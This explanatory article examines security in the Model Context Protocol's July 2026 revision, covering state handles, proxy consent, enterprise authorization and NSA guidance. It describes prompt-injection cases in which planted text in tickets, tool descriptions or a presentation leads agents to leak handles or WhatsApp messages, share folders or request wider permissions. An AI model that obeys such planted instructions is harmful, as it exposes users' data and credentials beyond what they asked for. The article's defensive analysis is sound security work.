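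A confused deputy attack can also happen before any token exists. Some MCP servers act as proxies for another company's service and use a single identity with that service for all clients. After a user has approved the proxy once, the service may store that approval in the browser and skip its consent page next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the proxy and send the user a link. If the user opens it, the access code goes to the attacker without the user being asked for consent. The rules therefore require such a proxy to show its own consent page for each client, including the address that will receive the code. Deprecating automatic registration probably won't make this page unnecessary, because the replacement also lets unknown clients identify themselves to the proxy.

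The July revision also names an official extension for large companies, Enterprise-Managed Authorization. Employees normally approve each client for each server themselves, so nobody has a full list of what they have approved. With the extension, the client sends a request to the company's login service, which applies an administrator's policy and issues a signed statement. The MCP server's authorization server checks the statement and issues a token as usual. According to Descope, the administrator can end all of a departing employee's agent access in one place.

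### What changed when sessions disappeared

Before July 2026, a server could give a client a session number, which the client sent back in a header with each request. The server used the number to keep track of information such as the contents of a shopping cart. The maintainers removed sessions so that any copy of a server can answer any request. Instead, the model now carries identifiers called state handles, such as a cart number, between calls.

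According to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the maintainers removed sessions from the protocol because sessions never worked reliably. ChatGPT, for instance, started a new session for every tool call, so a cart stored under one session was gone by the next call. An automated survey of 1,000 open-source servers found that 90.0% did not use session IDs in their own code, while 2.5% stored application data under them and 0.5% stored login data. Removing sessions therefore took no protection away from most servers.

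*MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, VentureBeat, 7 September 2026) objects that the revision moves security checks from the protocol to individual developers. A session number stayed in a header that the model never saw, but a handle is part of the conversation. Kale argues that planted text in a support ticket could therefore get an agent to reveal a handle, which the attacker could use as a credential. The article builds partly on *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* (Pik, Backslash Security, 2026).

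Kale is right that handles are more exposed. Alexander had already acknowledged in the proposal that they would end up in chat logs and in the instructions given to other agents. But the headline goes too far, because the Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. An attacker who has the victim's handle but not the victim's token should not be able to use it. Alexander compares a handle to the identifier in a Google Docs address, which anyone may see but only people with permission can use to open the document.

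The rules leave a gap. A server *must not* accept a handle as proof of identity, but it only *should* tie each handle to the user who created it. A developer could require every caller to log in, which seems to satisfy the first rule, and still let any logged-in user open any cart. The second rule would stop this, so it ought to be mandatory for every server with logins. It would also stop an attacker who plants their own handle, for example to make the victim's agent save documents in the attacker's workspace, because the handle and the token would belong to different people.

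Kale's warning fits servers without logins much better. Such a server can check only the handle, as Alexander concedes, so anyone who obtains the handle can use it until it expires. Alexander recommends long, random handles that expire quickly. The risk depends on what the handle gives access to. A stranger can do little harm with access to a shopping cart, but a handle might also control a web browser logged in to the user's accounts.

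The earlier guidance also told developers to tie each session to a user themselves, so the claim that the protocol used to do the checking is mostly wrong. Even the official Python kit's session manager looked up sessions by number alone, so a logged-in user with a leaked number could take over another user's session. Descope makes a more convincing version of the objection, which is that developers knew a session number was sensitive but may not think to protect a cart number, because it looks like ordinary business data.

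A network gateway that reads web requests can see the handles sent to a remote server, because they travel as tool arguments. The July revision also lets a server choose arguments to be copied into a header, where a gateway can check them more easily. Pik's further claim that gateways can't see handles is true of local servers, which exchange no network traffic with their clients.

The revision also requires a server that needs information from the user halfway through a call to ask only while it is handling that client's request, which was previously just a recommendation. This makes it harder to surprise users with a password request unrelated to anything they are doing. However, the server may also give the client a block of data to return with the answer, and Pik warns that someone could alter it on the way, for example to change a payment amount. The server has to sign this data or keep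 the important parts itself.

The revision also deprecates a feature that let servers use the client's language model. Servers that need a model will have to connect to a provider directly and hold their own keys. This is a real drawback, given how many attackers went after provider keys in 2026.

MCP Apps, another official extension, may offer a more direct way to steal a credential because it lets a server display an interactive page inside the host. The extension is optional for servers, and the host runs the page in a sandbox. But the sandbox doesn't stop the page from looking like the editor's own login form, and a developer who types a password into it gives that password to the server's operator. Hosts could reduce this risk by clearly marking such pages as coming from the server and showing their own login prompts in a different part of the screen.

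### The NSA's advice of May 2026

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign intelligence and also advises the government and defence companies on computer security. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that MCP has spread faster than its security has developed. The sheet predates the July revision, which answers some of its concerns about the protocol:

| The NSA's concern or recommendation | What the July 2026 rules provide |
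|---|---|
| Authorization is optional, and many servers have none | It is still optional |
| The protocol doesn't tie a session to a user | Sessions are gone, and servers with authorization check a token on every request, but tying handles to users is only a recommendation |
| The protocol doesn't require tokens to expire or change | Short lives are a recommendation, and some renewal tokens must change regularly |
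| A server can gain new abilities without fresh approval | A client can ask for notice of changes, but the user need not approve them |
| Servers should check arguments more strictly | Developers can describe the permitted arguments in more detail |
| Audit logs are poor or missing | There is a common way to trace a request across services, but no compulsory audit log |
| Messages should carry signatures, expiry times and protection against reuse | The July changes include none of these |

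The missing approval step is more serious than the missing signatures. Few of the attacks in 2025 and 2026 altered messages between client and server, and a malicious server could sign its own messages. Signatures would mainly help against a compromised gateway that alters the messages passing through it.

By contrast, the NSA cites a demonstration by Invariant Labs that depended on an unapproved change. A malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a hostile one after the second use. The new description got the agent to reveal the user's WhatsApp messages through a different, trusted server. The July revision no longer allows a list of tools to change as a side effect of other requests, but a malicious server can ignore that rule, so the client has to detect the change, for example by pinning the approved description.

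Organisations have to implement most of the NSA's recommendations themselves, because a new version of the protocol can't do it for them. These recommendations include running each tool in a sandbox, filtering outgoing traffic, recording every call with its arguments and the caller's identity, and keeping an inventory of servers. The NSA also advises companies to scan their own networks for unapproved MCP servers, which seems especially useful for finding those that developers installed without telling their security team.

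The NSA's advice to prefer a local server for private data keeps the data away from a remote operator, but a local server can still send it elsewhere. `postmark-mcp` ran locally and copied its users' email to a stranger. The NSA also advises reviewing a server's code before using it, which would have helped more in that case if the company using the server had also reviewed the updates.

### Where defences are still missing

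*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by who is in a position to stop them. It divides MCP into six layers: the model, the host, the client, the server with its tools, the network connection, and the registries and other suppliers. For each attack, it identifies the earliest layer that could prevent it and a second layer that could limit the damage. For example, a registry might refuse to list a malicious package, and a sandbox on the user's machine might contain the package if the registry listed it anyway.

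Rostamzadeh and colleagues then assigned existing defences from researchers and companies to these layers. Most, such as filters for poisoned descriptions, dealt with tools. The host, the network connection and the supply chain had the least protection. The mapping covers defences that people have proposed or built, so it doesn't show what companies use. Many companies already have firewalls and sandboxes that protect MCP servers, though they weren't designed for MCP.

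The July revision mainly helps with the connection between client and server, and does much less for the other two weak layers, which account for some of the worst cases. Coding agents ran the false Sentry fix because their hosts let them, and LiteLLM's malicious releases came through its normal supply chain. The maintainers can recommend approval dialogs and signed packages, but application makers and registries have to provide them. The replies to Shaikh and Montaruli showed that vendors tend to see this as someone else's job.

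### What a valid token doesn't show

Even a perfect authorization system only establishes who is calling and what that person has allowed. As Dissanayaka points out about OAuth, it doesn't establish whether the agent should have made the request. Suppose the board presentation contains planted instructions to share the whole folder with an outside address. If the assistant obeys, its token is genuine, names the file store and may well cover sharing, so the file store has no basis for refusing the request.

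The user consents only once, when the assistant first connects, and the assistant may then make hundreds of calls under that consent. A web shop that uses OAuth normally does a few predictable things with a customer's permission, but an agent chooses its actions as it goes, partly based on text written by strangers, so the user can't foresee them all.

Narrow permissions reduce the damage an attack can do. If the assistant's token allowed only reading, the file store would reject a request to share the folder, and its response would identify the missing permission.

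The July rules then allow the client to ask the user for the missing permission, which is convenient when a task really has grown. But planted text can trigger the same request. The user would see that the assistant is asking for permission to share files, but not that a sentence in a presentation had prompted it. The host could help by showing the user's original request beside the new permission, because someone who had asked only for a presentation might wonder why the assistant needed to share anything.

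The OAuth authorization rules also don't cover most of what happens on the user's own computer. They aren't meant for STDIO servers, which run locally, so they don't address planted configuration files or malicious local packages.

### How widely developers follow the rules

According to Kale, all four of the main official software kits supported the July revision by the end of the first day, and Sentry and Linear were among the early users. Anthropic was then still adding support to its Claude products. A new kit protects a server only after the server's developer installs it. Even then, the kit can't easily check who owns a handle, because the protocol treats handles as ordinary text. Alexander suggests that a later proposal could mark handles as such, which might let the kits check ownership automatically.

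The older rules are a better test, since developers have had more time to adopt them. Clients have had to name the intended server since June 2025, but in September 2026 WorkOS (2026) described this step, and the server's matching check, as "still widely omitted". WorkOS sells login software, so it has an interest in finding such gaps. However, Zhou and colleagues found login flaws in every OAuth server they tested, which is consistent with WorkOS's claim, although their sample wasn't typical.

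The maintainers will have to support both old and new behaviour for some time. Client makers have a strong reason to keep accepting servers with outdated authorization, because refusing them all would remove many of the tools users want. The next revision of the Model Context Protocol was planned for December 2026 but is now targeted for 30 March 2027.
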